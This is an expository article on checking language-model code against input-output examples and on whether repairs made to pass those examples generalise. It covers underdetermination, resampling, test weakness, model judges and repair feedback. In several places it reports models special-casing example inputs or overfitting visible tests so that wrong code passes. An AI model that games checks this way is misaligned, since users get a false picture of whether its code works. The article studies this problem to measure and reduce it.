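# Input-output examples as a check on code written by language models, and whether repairs made to pass them hold on unseen inputs

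## What an input-output example says about a function, and what it leaves open

A language model is a computer system trained on a very large body of text and code to predict how a text continues. Programmers use such models to write software. The user describes in words a function, which is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns an output, and the model generates source code one small chunk at a time, as it does prose. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next chunk, and the surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same request can yield different functions on different runs. Generating the code does not involve running it, and a user who cannot program is unlikely to be able to judge the code by reading it.

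Such a user can still write down a few inputs and the output each should produce. Each pair is an *input-output example*. The *target function* is the behaviour the user wants on all inputs, including those the user didn't write down.

### Running the code and comparing

Some faulty code fails to run or crashes partway, so the fault is hard to miss. Other code runs smoothly but returns the wrong output for some inputs, which is called a *semantic error*. In *SemGuard*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults of two small code-writing models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen-Coder-7B, and found that more than 60% were semantic errors. In one case, the task was to complete a string of brackets with as few insertions as possible. Every line of the model's code was valid, but it stored the first bracket of the string and based everything afterwards on that, when it needed to keep a running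 count of the brackets still open.

An example catches a semantic error by serving as a test. A checking program runs the function on the example's input and compares the result with the output the user wrote down. The function passes if the two match, and fails if they differ or if it crashes or runs too long. Some time limit is necessary because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The comparison is mechanical, so it doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own code. But a pass shows only that the function and the target agree on that one input.

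### Three integers

Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, illustrate the difficulty with a very small task. The inputs are three integers, each from 0 to 20, and the target function checks whether the third is the sum of the first two. The user supplies three examples:

- f(1, 2, 3) = true
- f(10, 5, 2) = false
- f(5, 2, 3) = false

A function that always returns true fails the second and third examples. But the model might write a function that checks whether the three integers are increasing. That function returns true for 1, 2, 3 and false for the other two triples, so it passes all three examples despite being the wrong function. Two other wrong functions also pass. One checks whether the first two integers add up to no more than the third, and the other checks whether the first integer is 1.

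Now the user adds f(2, 3, 4) = false. These integers are increasing, so the function returns true and fails. An input like this one, on which the current function and the target give different outputs, is a *counterexample*. The user can throw the function away and ask the model for a fresh one, which is *resampling*, or can show the model the failure and have it change the code, which is *repair*. Here is one repair:

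```
if (a, b, c) == (2, 3, 4): return False
return a < b < c
```

And here is another:

```
return a + b == c
```

Both repairs pass all four examples, so the test results alone don't distinguish them. The first is *special-casing*, where the code recognises a particular example input and returns its stored output. It changes the answer on only one of the 9,261 possible triples and leaves every other mistake in place. For example, it still wrongly returns true for 1, 2, 5 and false for 1, 1, 2. The second repair replaces the rule and is correct on every triple.

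The first repair *overfits*, which means it passes the given examples but is wrong on other inputs that matter. Special-casing is the crudest way to overfit and the easiest to spot in the code. A repair can also replace the whole rule and still overfit. If the model had switched to `a + b <= c`, the new function would contain no stored answers and pass all four examples, but it would still be wrong on 1, 2, 5.

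Models do write code that special-cases the examples. On another task, Fu and colleagues supplied the examples 17 → 34, 35 → 52 and −21 → −4, where the target adds 17. Llama-2-7b-chat wrote three `if` statements, one per example, and returned zero for everything else. The related model CodeLlama-7b-Instruct squared the input, subtracted ten and kept the remainder after division by 100. The lookup code passes all three examples even though nothing in it adds 17, while the formula, which is at least a general rule of some kind, fails all three. All six models in the study sometimes produced lookup code, Llama-2 most often.

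### Why the examples cannot settle the matter alone

Better examples than the three above would help, but they still would not determine the function. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, contains a counting argument that applies here. Each of the 9,261 triples can have the answer true or false, so there are 2^9261 different functions from triples to answers. Three examples fix three answers and leave 2^9258 functions that pass. For any triple the user did not mention, exactly half of these functions return true and half return false. A fourth example would halve the number of remaining functions. To leave only one, the user would have to supply the answer for every triple, which would make the function unnecessary. If the inputs are strings of any length, infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples.

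Nearly all of those functions are gibberish no programmer would write, but ruling them out for that reason requires a view, separate from the examples, about which functions are likely. Examples are informative about unseen inputs only when combined with such a view. By the textbook's no-free-lunch theorem, if every function were equally likely to be the target, all methods of predicting outputs on unseen inputs, including guessing, would do equally well.

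Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, write the missing information down as two separate objects. One is a *prior over programs*, p⁰(f), which records how probable each program is before anyone has checked an example. The other is an input distribution μ, which records how often each input comes up among those the user cares about. From μ comes the *error rate* of a function f against the target f*:

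err(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f*(x)], with x drawn from μ

A function's error rate is the share of relevant inputs on which it is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, a program that contradicts any example drops to probability zero, and the probabilities of the remaining programs scale up in proportion so that they again sum to one.

Examples therefore eliminate the programs that don't fit them, but leave the relative odds of the remaining programs unchanged. If "increasing" was three times as probable as "third is the sum" at the start, it is still three times as probable after f(1, 2, 3), f(10, 5, 2) and f(5, 2, 3).

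The traditional way to rank candidate rules is by shortness, following Ockham's razor, and it often works. It fails for the function of three integers, where the shortest of the rules above is `a == 1`. That rule also fits the fourth example, since f(2, 3, 4) should be false and 2 is not 1. A user who relied on shortness would need another example, such as f(1, 2, 5) = false, to rule it out. Shortness also depends on the language in which the rules are written. The textbook's example is the condition that an odd number of three yes-or-no variables are true. Expressing this in terms of the three variables takes a large decision tree, but it takes only one symbol in a language that has a name for the condition.

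A description in words narrows down the intended function far more than examples do. "Check whether the third integer is the sum of the first two" rules out every other candidate. Even a function's name can reveal what it should do, which is why Fu and colleagues called every function in their benchmark `Puzzle`. When they used examples in place of descriptions, their models' scores fell by over 60%. But a description can be ambiguous. A user who asks for a function to "check whether the numbers add up" may get one that returns true whenever any of the three is the sum of the other two. The user's example that f(5, 2, 3) is false rules out that function, because 5 is the sum of 2 and 3.

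### Programming by example, from Lisp to language models

*Programming by example* means producing a program from examples alone. It is much older than language models, and its history is largely about what the choice among programs that fit the examples was based on.

*Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (1975) describes a system that inferred certain recursive Lisp functions from a single input-output pair. Two years later, Summers's *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* described THESYS, which worked out a computation that would produce each example's output, looked for a recurrence linking those computations, and turned the recurrence into a program. Its preference for some functions over others came from this method, which could only find functions with that kind of regularity.

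Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied online help forums where people who could not program mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. In one thread, a user needed to extract phone numbers from messy lines of text. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first "]" and failed on a line with no bracket. The second took the three characters before the first hyphen and the eight after it, and failed on a line with a hyphenated name. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, which satisfied the user. The expert was repairing a program from counterexamples, as language models now do. Gulwani points out that the expert could also have required digits instead of arbitrary characters, or required the number to begin with 865. These programs may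 well give the same output on every line in the user's spreadsheet, in which case the difference would not matter to her until she added a number from another area code.

Gulwani's system took over the expert's role and typically needed one to four rounds. It became Flash Fill, which shipped in Excel 2013, according to Microsoft Research's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*. Its first way of favoring some programs over others was a restricted language, built by hand for text manipulation, that could cut out substrings, join them, match simple patterns, and use limited loops and conditions. The system could not return a program outside this language, whether that program was absurd or exactly what the user wanted.

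Many programs in such a language can still fit the same example. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, list five ways to extract "706" from "425-706-7709", including taking the second number, the second-to-last run of letters or digits, or the text between the first and last hyphens. Their system ranked the candidates, preferring simpler and more general programs. According to *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019), later designers heavily tuned such rankings so that the top program would be the one a user probably expected, even after very few examples. Other tools leave the choice to the user; *ValiAssist* (2026) cites Wrangler and SUGILITE, which show users previews or ask them for confirmation.

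Neural networks changed how systems searched for programs, but the examples could still be ambiguous. *RobustFill* (2017), a network that predicted programs from examples, had a published failure on a task that involved reformatting international phone numbers. A program could reproduce the examples by taking the second and third characters, the first two digits, or the first number, but only some of these rules worked on new inputs.

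With large language models the restricted language became optional, since the model can write Python or any other general-purpose language. The preference for one program over another that fits the same examples now comes mostly from training. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that models with only general training were poor at the task. After further training on synthetic problems, a model with 33 billion parameters solved 82% of a set of text-editing problems, against 33% for Flash Fill. It almost never succeeded on the first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, and the system discarded those that contradicted the examples. On 88% of the problems at least one attempt was fully correct. The six-point gap is due to underdetermination, since the model had written a correct program but the system chose a wrong one that passed the same examples.

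Evidence is mixed on how well a model's training helps it choose the right function among those that fit the examples. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) reports that a general pretrained model, given a small number of labelled cases, often proposed the exact rule among programs that were then filtered by running them, on tasks such as testing whether a number is prime. Chan and Cotterell sampled programs from six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, grouped the programs that behaved alike, and compared the probability of the most probable group with how often it was the target. Every model was overconfident, with that group being right far less often than its probability implied. They note that benchmark functions may not be the ones people would find plausible, which could account for part of the mismatch.

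### Two sets of examples, four outcomes

To find out whether a function that passes its examples is also correct on other inputs, researchers split the examples into two sets. The *visible examples* are given to the model or the repair loop, or used to check its code, while it works. The *hidden tests* are kept back and used only to judge the final function. The usual score is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k generated functions passes the tests used for judging, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which tests those were. If each independent attempt at a task has a 30% chance of passing, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@10 is about 0.97.

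Take the four examples of the three-integer task as visible, and let f(1, 2, 5) = false and f(1, 1, 2) = true be the hidden tests. All four combinations can occur:

| Function | Visible examples | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Third is the sum of the first two | pass | pass |
| Increasing, with 2, 3, 4 special-cased | pass | fail |
| Always true | fail | fail |
| Any one of the three is the sum of the other two | fail | pass |

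The second row is the dangerous one for users, who normally have no hidden tests and see only the first column of results. The last row occurs because the two hidden tests are too few, and neither contains a triple whose first or second integer is the sum of the other two. The same combination of results can occur when the user has mistyped a visible example. A correct function then fails that example, and repairing the function to pass it makes the function worse. Gulwani allowed for this by having the spreadsheet tool report a likely mistake in the user's examples.

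Hidden tests are also finite, so passing them is evidence of correctness, not proof. Fu and colleagues went further than most by following their stored tests with Pex, a tool that generates new inputs to exercise as much of the code as possible. When Pex found no disagreement with a reference solution, they counted the function as correct, but described that conclusion as approximate. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree on every input, so nothing stronger is available for programs in general. If a function takes only three integers from 0 to 20, however, a computer can try all 9,261 triples, provided there is a correct function to compare against.

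## Detecting wrong functions by running them on the examples

Online programming contests judge entries by running them, and most systems that check a model's code copy this procedure. Each problem comes with a written description, one or two public examples (visible examples), and a larger private set (hidden tests) that determines whether an entry is accepted.

### Running, comparing and discarding

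The system asks the model for one or more functions, then runs each one on every example's input. Unfamiliar code can delete files or send data elsewhere, so a careful system runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that it can throw away afterwards. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each run a fresh sandbox with no network access.

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the rest of the check into two operations. One runs the code and records the output. The other compares that output with the expected one and gives one of the six verdicts used in contests: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, compile error or runtime error. The checker stops at the first example a candidate fails, which saves time but leaves unknown whether the candidate would have passed the others.

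The time limit has to be long enough for a correct but slow function to finish. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, allowed one second or four times as long as a reference solution took, whichever was longer. A user without a reference solution has to guess a suitable limit.

When outputs are whole numbers, true/false values or text, a test can require an exact match. With decimals, an exact match can reject correct code. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a correct adding function would fail an exact comparison with 0.3. Tests therefore usually accept any answer within a small tolerance. Other tasks have several acceptable answers, such as any shortest route between two cities. The user can add a rule for breaking ties, or someone can write a *checker*, a small program that decides whether a given output is acceptable.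 *AutoCode* (2025), a system that prepares test material for contest problems, produces such checkers. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that DeepMind's team instead replaced the expected output in such examples with the most canonical answer, which gave its contest-programming system a slight advantage.

The system then discards every candidate that failed an example. If none are left, it can get more candidates or try to repair one. If several are left, it has to choose between them some other way, because they all passed the examples. Li and Ellis's system picks one at random. AlphaCode prefers candidates whose outputs on new inputs match those of many others.

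### When the example is the mistake

A failure shows that the function and the example disagree, but the fault may be in the example, since even careful people make mistakes. HumanEval is a set of 164 small Python tasks that researchers use to score models, each with a reference solution written by a person. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, rewrote the reference solutions and found 18 faults in the originals. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, was missing a pair of brackets, so Python applied the 30-day limit for April, June, September and November to every month, and the function rejected 12-31-1999. If a test writer had used that solution to work out the expected output for that date, every correct date checker would have failed the test.

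Models that write tests also get expected outputs wrong. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), about 28% of 14,320 model-written tests were unusable, and wrong expected outputs accounted for 15.6% of those failures.

If candidates that otherwise differ all fail an example, the example may be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues used this sign when preparing MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, for their experiments. They dropped 28 tasks on which every function that passed the basic tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it, because they concluded that the tests were broken. The main cause was that the code for comparing numbers within a tolerance crashed on very large numbers. But candidates can also all fail because they misread the request in the same way. Sometimes neither the example nor the function is clearly wrong. In one HumanEval task, the description didn't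 specify how to handle an empty list, and functions that raised an error failed because the test required them to return an empty list. In all these cases, the user has to look at the example again.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a wrong function can still pass. Liu and colleagues describe a function that ChatGPT wrote to return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The function sorts the common elements, but its last line converts them to a set, and Python sets don't keep their elements in order. HumanEval's own inputs include the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], for which the answer is [2, 3, 4]. The function passes only because Python stores small sets of small whole numbers in eight slots by their remainder after division by 8, which puts 2, 3 and 4 in order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], 8 goes in the first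 slot and the function returns 8, 1, 6.

How much a pass is worth depends on how common such accidents are. Suppose a share p of the model's candidates are correct, and a share q of the wrong ones pass all the examples. Suppose also that correct candidates always pass, which holds if the examples are right and the time limit is generous. Then a share p of all candidates are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)q are wrong and pass. The chance that a passing function is correct is therefore

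P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the examples let through one wrong function in ten (q = 0.1). If 30% of the candidates are correct (p = 0.3), then 300 correct functions pass along with 70 of the 700 wrong ones, and a passing function is correct with probability 300/370, or 0.81. If 5% are correct (p = 0.05), then 50 correct functions pass along with 95 of the 950 wrong ones, and the probability is 50/145, or 0.34. The examples reject the same share of wrong functions in both cases, but on the harder task most of the functions that pass are wrong.

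If a wrong function passes the examples with probability q, a pass multiplies the odds that the function is correct by 1/q. With q = 0.1, odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19.

A user normally knows neither p nor q, but a system that generates many candidates can measure what fraction of them pass. Since every correct candidate passes, p cannot be higher than that fraction. If only 1% pass, then at most 1% are correct, and a pass means little unless the examples reject almost every wrong candidate. AlphaCode's contest problems came with fewer than two examples on average, and those examples eliminated more than 99% of its candidates. Even when examples reject 99% of wrong candidates, a passing candidate has only a 9% chance of being correct if one candidate in a thousand is correct.

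Published papers use "false positive rate" in two ways. In *AutoCode*, it is the share of wrong programs that pass, or q. In the AlphaCode paper, it is the share of passing programs that are wrong, or one minus the value of a pass. In the example with p = 0.05, the first is 10% and the second is 66%.

### Sampling until something passes

If nothing passes, an obvious response is to ask the model for another function, and to keep asking until one passes. This makes it more likely that the user gets a function at all. But it doesn't make that function more trustworthy. Each attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the earlier failures have no effect on it. The first function to pass is therefore correct with the same probability, p / (p + (1 − p)q), whether it came on the first attempt or the fiftieth. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the outcomes are:

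| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct function | Returns a wrong function | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| 50 | 34% | 66% | under 0.1% |

Stroebl and colleagues tested this limit on real models. They generated at least 200 functions per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task with each model. They used each benchmark's original tests as the check, and much larger test suites to determine which of the passing functions were correct. They then estimated how accurate each model would be with unlimited attempts if it returned its first passing function. Weaker models were still less accurate because more of their passing functions were wrong. Several could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

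The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, but such tasks were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing functions were correct.

Their results also show that the more attempts a model had needed, the more likely its passing function was to be wrong. This seems to contradict the table above, but it can happen even if attempts are independent, because some tasks are harder than others. The model solves most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after that are mostly hard, with a low p.

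Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of repeated attempts to Llama 3.1 8B. The model treats 58% of tasks as easy and the rest as hard. Llama writes a correct function 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and a quarter of wrong functions pass the examples. About 17% of the functions that pass on the first attempt are therefore wrong. After one failure, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. Of the functions that then pass on the second attempt, 42% are wrong, and this rises to 58% on the third. A pass after several failures is therefore weaker evidence that a function is correct than a pass on an early attempt.

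Whether to keep trying depends on how much harm a wrong function does. Suppose a correct function is worth 1, a wrong one that passes is worth −C, and getting nothing is worth 0. Accepting a passing function is then worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above C/(1 + C). For C = 4 the threshold is 0.8. The earlier example with p = 0.3 just meets it, and the one with p = 0.05 falls far below it. Stroebl and colleagues measured the best number of attempts for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At C = 4 it was five or fewer for all four, even when computation was treated as free. At higher values of C, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all.

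These results apply to a system that returns the first function to pass and makes no use of the failures. Showing the model its failures changes the distribution it draws from, so the argument does not apply to repair. Better models also raise p. According to *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), current models already solve nearly all of HumanEval and MBPP on the first attempt, and a pass on such tasks is strong evidence that the function is correct. The limit still applies to tasks that are hard for current models. Stroebl and colleagues had no explanation for why errors among passing functions rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models.

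### Writing a correct program and choosing it

When many candidates pass the examples, the user may get a wrong one even if a correct one is among them. That is why Li and Ellis's system wrote a correct program for 88% of text-editing problems but returned one for only 82%.

The 88% depends on whether p is high enough for at least one sampled program to be correct, and generating more samples can only raise it. The 82% also depends on q, and falls when many wrong programs pass the examples. Reporting only the first kind of figure leaves out the errors a user would meet. The FlashFill++ paper, which describes a successor to Excel's Flash Fill, does this.

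The gap is small here because the model had trained on similar problems. When Li and Ellis trained a smaller model on an easier set of text-editing problems with a different distribution, its accuracy dropped from 76% to 59%.

The gap was far larger for AlphaCode. With a million candidates per problem, its largest model wrote at least one program that passed the examples on 92% of the problems in a validation set. The system could submit ten programs per problem for judging, and even with careful selection it solved only 34% of the problems. On more than half of the problems, it had programs that passed the examples, but none of the ten it submitted was correct.

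### How often wrong functions pass

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well tests detect wrong functions written by models. The HumanEval benchmark had fewer than ten tests per task on average. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task and altered these automatically to produce many more, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. They used corrected reference solutions to compute the expected outputs. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, had 764 tests per task on average, and almost all of the 26 models scored lower on it than on HumanEval.

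The first two columns of the table below are the published scores for one attempt per task. The other two follow from these scores, assuming that the larger test suite judges every function correctly.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed enlarged tests | Passing functions that were wrong | Wrong functions that passed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% | 0.27 |
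| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 18% | 0.16 |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% | 0.07 |

The last column shows that q depends on the model as well as the tests. The same tests caught 93% of StarCoder's wrong functions but only about half of GPT-4's, probably because a weak model's wrong functions often fail on ordinary inputs, while most of a strong model's mistakes involve unusual inputs that the tests left out. A stronger model therefore has a higher q as well as a higher p. In this table the two roughly cancel out, so a function that passed was about as likely to be correct if it came from GPT-4 as if it came from StarCoder.

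This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that functions that pass are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. A weak model given one attempt per task passes mostly on easy tasks, but with unlimited attempts it also produces passing functions for hard tasks, and many of those are wrong.

The AlphaCode team checked one passing program by hand for each of 50 problems that a smaller version of the system had solved. On HumanEval, 30% of these programs were wrong, and on APPS, a larger collection of programming problems, 60% were. On the team's own contest data, 62% were wrong, which fell to 4% after the team raised the average number of tests per problem from 12 to 204 and dropped problems with too few tests. These rates are high partly because the model had up to a million attempts at each contest problem, so a wrong program could pass by chance even if that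 was very unlikely on any one attempt.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, treats HumanEval+ and several later benchmarks as useful only for comparison with earlier work. But newer models still write wrong code that passes tests.

Chen and colleagues made the most direct recent measurement of q, using tasks that involved code quietly broken by a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite. In one part of the study, models wrote whole replacement programs and the check ran each one on a typical input. Of the wrong programs that ran without crashing, 52% from gpt-oss-20b passed, as did 65% from qwen3.6 and 71% from GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were the hardest to catch, as with GPT-4 on HumanEval. If half of the programs that run are correct and q is 0.65, a pass raises the chance that a program is correct only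 from 50% to 61%. These tasks are an unfavourable case because the changes in behaviour mostly affect unusual inputs, which a typical example misses by design.

Other studies report the share of passing code that is wrong. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, used small tasks where the code had to work and resist attack. Their visible and hidden tests covered different kinds of behaviour, so a program could not pass the hidden tests just by handling near-copies of the visible ones. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied a model fixing reported problems in whole repositories. Users rarely supply a test with such a report, so a model wrote one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) re-examined 11,041 fixes by leading coding agents that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified,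 a benchmark that also consists of reported problems in whole repositories.

| Study | What the code had passed | Passing code that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Visible tests of small security-related tasks | 5.6% to 18.8% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, before any repair | A model-written test, whole repositories | 21.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 33.0% (GPT-4o) |
| *SWE-ABS* | Official benchmark tests, whole repositories | 19.8% |

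The figures for repositories do not apply to small functions, since a change to a large program can break something far from the code under test. All of these figures are probably underestimates, because the stricter tests that exposed the wrong code are finite too. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), one coding agent audited 20,375 contest submissions and found 589 that had passed even the official tests despite containing a confirmed bug.

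Passing the examples does the most damage when it leads the checker to stop inspecting a program. In *MExAS* (2026), a model called Sol was given a large set of contest submissions and had to find all the programs that the contest judge had rejected. Sol ran the programs on the sample tests from the problem statements and concentrated on the programs that failed. It missed 197 of the 221 rejected programs that passed every sample test.

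### Asking the model instead

Examples miss many wrong programs, so an alternative is to have a model read the code and judge whether it is correct. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this on plausible wrong programs, which a model had written and which had passed some weak check, such as a tenth of the available tests. The evaluation included an equal number of correct programs, so guessing would be right half the time. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, and all three were biased towards calling wrong code correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and did not have this bias.

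In one case, a function had to check that every opening bracket in a string has a closing bracket after it. The program only compared the number of opening and closing brackets. GPT-3.5 judged it correct, yet when asked to write the function itself, its answer reflected the rule that the closing bracket must come second. Running the program on "><" would have exposed the fault.

Gu and colleagues also asked models to predict what a wrong program would output on a given input. Apart from GPT-4, the models often gave the output of a correct program instead. They seem to have based their answers on the code's apparent purpose. An interpreter avoids this error because it executes the code as written. Using a different model as the judge did not help much, since wrong programs that were hard for one model were about equally hard for the others.

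A model's confidence while writing code is also a poor guide to whether the code is correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, computed 17 scores for each generated program, including the probability the model assigned to its own code and a judging model's rating of it. They measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen failing program as riskier than a randomly chosen passing one, where chance is 50%. The best score for each model and benchmark did so only 60% to 70% of the time.

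The models in both studies are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may well be better judges. Even GPT-4's judgement was of some use. If its errors were evenly divided, it accepted about 80% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds of correctness by four. Passing the examples multiplies those odds by ten when q = 0.1, but only by about 1.5 when q = 0.65. A judge can also notice faults that the tests miss. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a few cases in which a model correctly rejected a function that had passed its tests. The advantage of execution is clearer for rejections. A judge like GPT-4 would reject a fifth of the correct functions, whereas a correct function fails an example only if the example or the checker is faulty.

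Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, make the strongest case for checking code without running it. In their system, DryRUN, the model makes up an input, traces its program on it line by line instead of running it, and revises the program if the trace looks wrong. On 80 recent contest problems, DryRUN with gpt-5-mini solved 67.5%, compared with 64.2% for CodeSIM, a system that runs its code on the public examples. With gemini-3-flash, DryRUN solved 69.6% and CodeSIM 74.6%. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

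The comparison suggests that one or two easy public examples help little in writing the code. It doesn't isolate the effect of running the examples, since the two systems also plan and revise differently. DryRUN still returned wrong code for about a third of the problems, without flagging which ones. A user with a few examples could run the finished functions on them and catch some of the wrong ones.

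## Repairing a function from a failed example

When a function fails an example, resampling generates a new one without using any information from the failure. Repair uses that information, but it also shows the model the wrong function, and the model may copy most of it.

### One round of repair

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, illustrate repair with a function that takes a day of the week and returns the number of days until the next Sunday, not counting today. A model might write this:

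```
days = ['SUN', 'MON', 'TUE', 'WED', 'THU', 'FRI', 'SAT']
def f(s):
    return (7 - days.index(s)) % 7
```

Python counts positions from 0, so Monday is at position 1 and the function returns 6. The `% 7` at the end keeps the remainder after division by 7. Suppose the user's examples are f('MON') = 6, f('WED') = 4 and f('SUN') = 7. The function passes the first two, but f('SUN') returns 0.

The system now builds a new prompt from the original request, the faulty code and a report of the failure, which gives the input 'SUN', the expected output 7 and the actual output 0. It may add an *execution trace*, which is a record of the values the code computed along the way. It may also add a diagnosis in words, written by the same model, another model or a person. Here the diagnosis is that taking the remainder turns 7 into 0, and the repair is to delete that step:

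```
    return 7 - days.index(s)
```

The system then runs the new function on all the examples, including those the old one passed, because a repair can fix one example and break another. The model might have fixed the answer, which was 7 too low, by adding 7 to every result. Then f('SUN') would be 7, as it should, but f('MON') would be 13.

If the new function passes every example, the loop stops. If it fails one, that failure goes into the next prompt. The loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds because it may never succeed. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) allowed seven models up to four rounds of repair on simple Python tasks. The first two rounds produced between 76% and 95% of the total improvement.

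The Sunday function has only seven possible inputs, and the repaired version is correct on all of them. Special-casing 'SUN' would also have worked, because it was the only input the original got wrong. Usually a function that fails one example is also wrong on many other inputs, and the repair has to correct those too.

### Kinds of feedback

At a minimum, a system can report that the function failed. The failing pair adds the input and the expected and actual outputs, and a trace adds the steps between input and output. For f('SUN'), the trace would show position 0, then 7 − 0 = 7, then a remainder of 0, so the correct answer, 7, appears one step before the end.

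Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, put this ranking in terms of information. They treat the fault as one wrong line L among n lines, and measure feedback by how far it reduces the uncertainty about which line it is. If 32 lines are equally suspect, finding the right one takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The trace determines the output, and the output determines the verdict, so

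I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

where I(L; x) is the information that x carries about L. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, and only when passing and failing are equally likely. If the model tries one of 1,000 equally likely edits, the verdict will almost certainly be "fail", and it carries about 0.011 bits on average.

The inequality limits what a model could learn from each kind of feedback, but the model may not be able to use all of that information. Without a trace, it has to work out the intermediate values. If it gets each step right with probability 0.98, it gets through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. With a trace, it can look the values up, although it may miss the relevant one in a long trace. The calculation also assumes that a single line is at fault. If the model misunderstood the request, the trace accurately records a program that does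 the wrong thing.

Wrong outputs are harder to repair than most crashes, because a crash usually points to a line near the fault. In Arimbur's experiments on HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of the functions that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and returned the wrong output.

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of feedback directly. It gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, one attempt to repair each of 572 faulty pieces of code. These came from small tasks and from whole repositories, and the models also saw a description of what the code should do.

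| Feedback | Repaired, average of five models |
|---|---|
| A bare notice that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| The failing tests, with expected outputs | 57.9% |
| A diagnosis by a model without the correct solution | 48.8% |
| A diagnosis by a model with the correct solution | 62.9% |

Showing the failing tests improved results by less than five points over the bare notice. A diagnosis written without the solution did worse than the notice, probably because GPT-4o-mini, which wrote it, is weaker than most of the models making the repairs. The last row is an upper bound, since a user who had the correct solution would not need a repair.

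A failure report still helps a model much more than leaving it to find the fault alone. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2024), in *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis*, found that four older open models were very poor at noticing errors in C programs. Given reports of the failures, the best model fixed 96 of 155 incorrect programs.

Twist and Zhang (2025), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested repair from a written diagnosis, without examples. Eight models each described a faulty function and then wrote a new one from the description. On functions with a planted bug, a neutral description led to a correct function about 38% of the time, compared with 52% when the model repaired the code directly. A neutral description can easily present the fault as intended behaviour. When the prompt for the description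 said that the code contained a bug, 57% of the new functions were correct.

The same models could repair at most 11% of their own failed functions, with or without a description. The repair prompt left out the original request. If the model had misread that request, the faulty code would not show what the user wanted, but a failed example would show at least part of it.

### Repair against resampling

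Any further attempt gives the model another chance to succeed, even without information about the failure. Researchers therefore have to compare repairs with an equal number of functions written from scratch to find out what the feedback contributes. If both take the same amount of compute, repair is the better choice on a given task when a repaired function is more likely to pass than a new one. This is hard to predict because both are likely to pass on easy tasks and unlikely to pass on hard ones.

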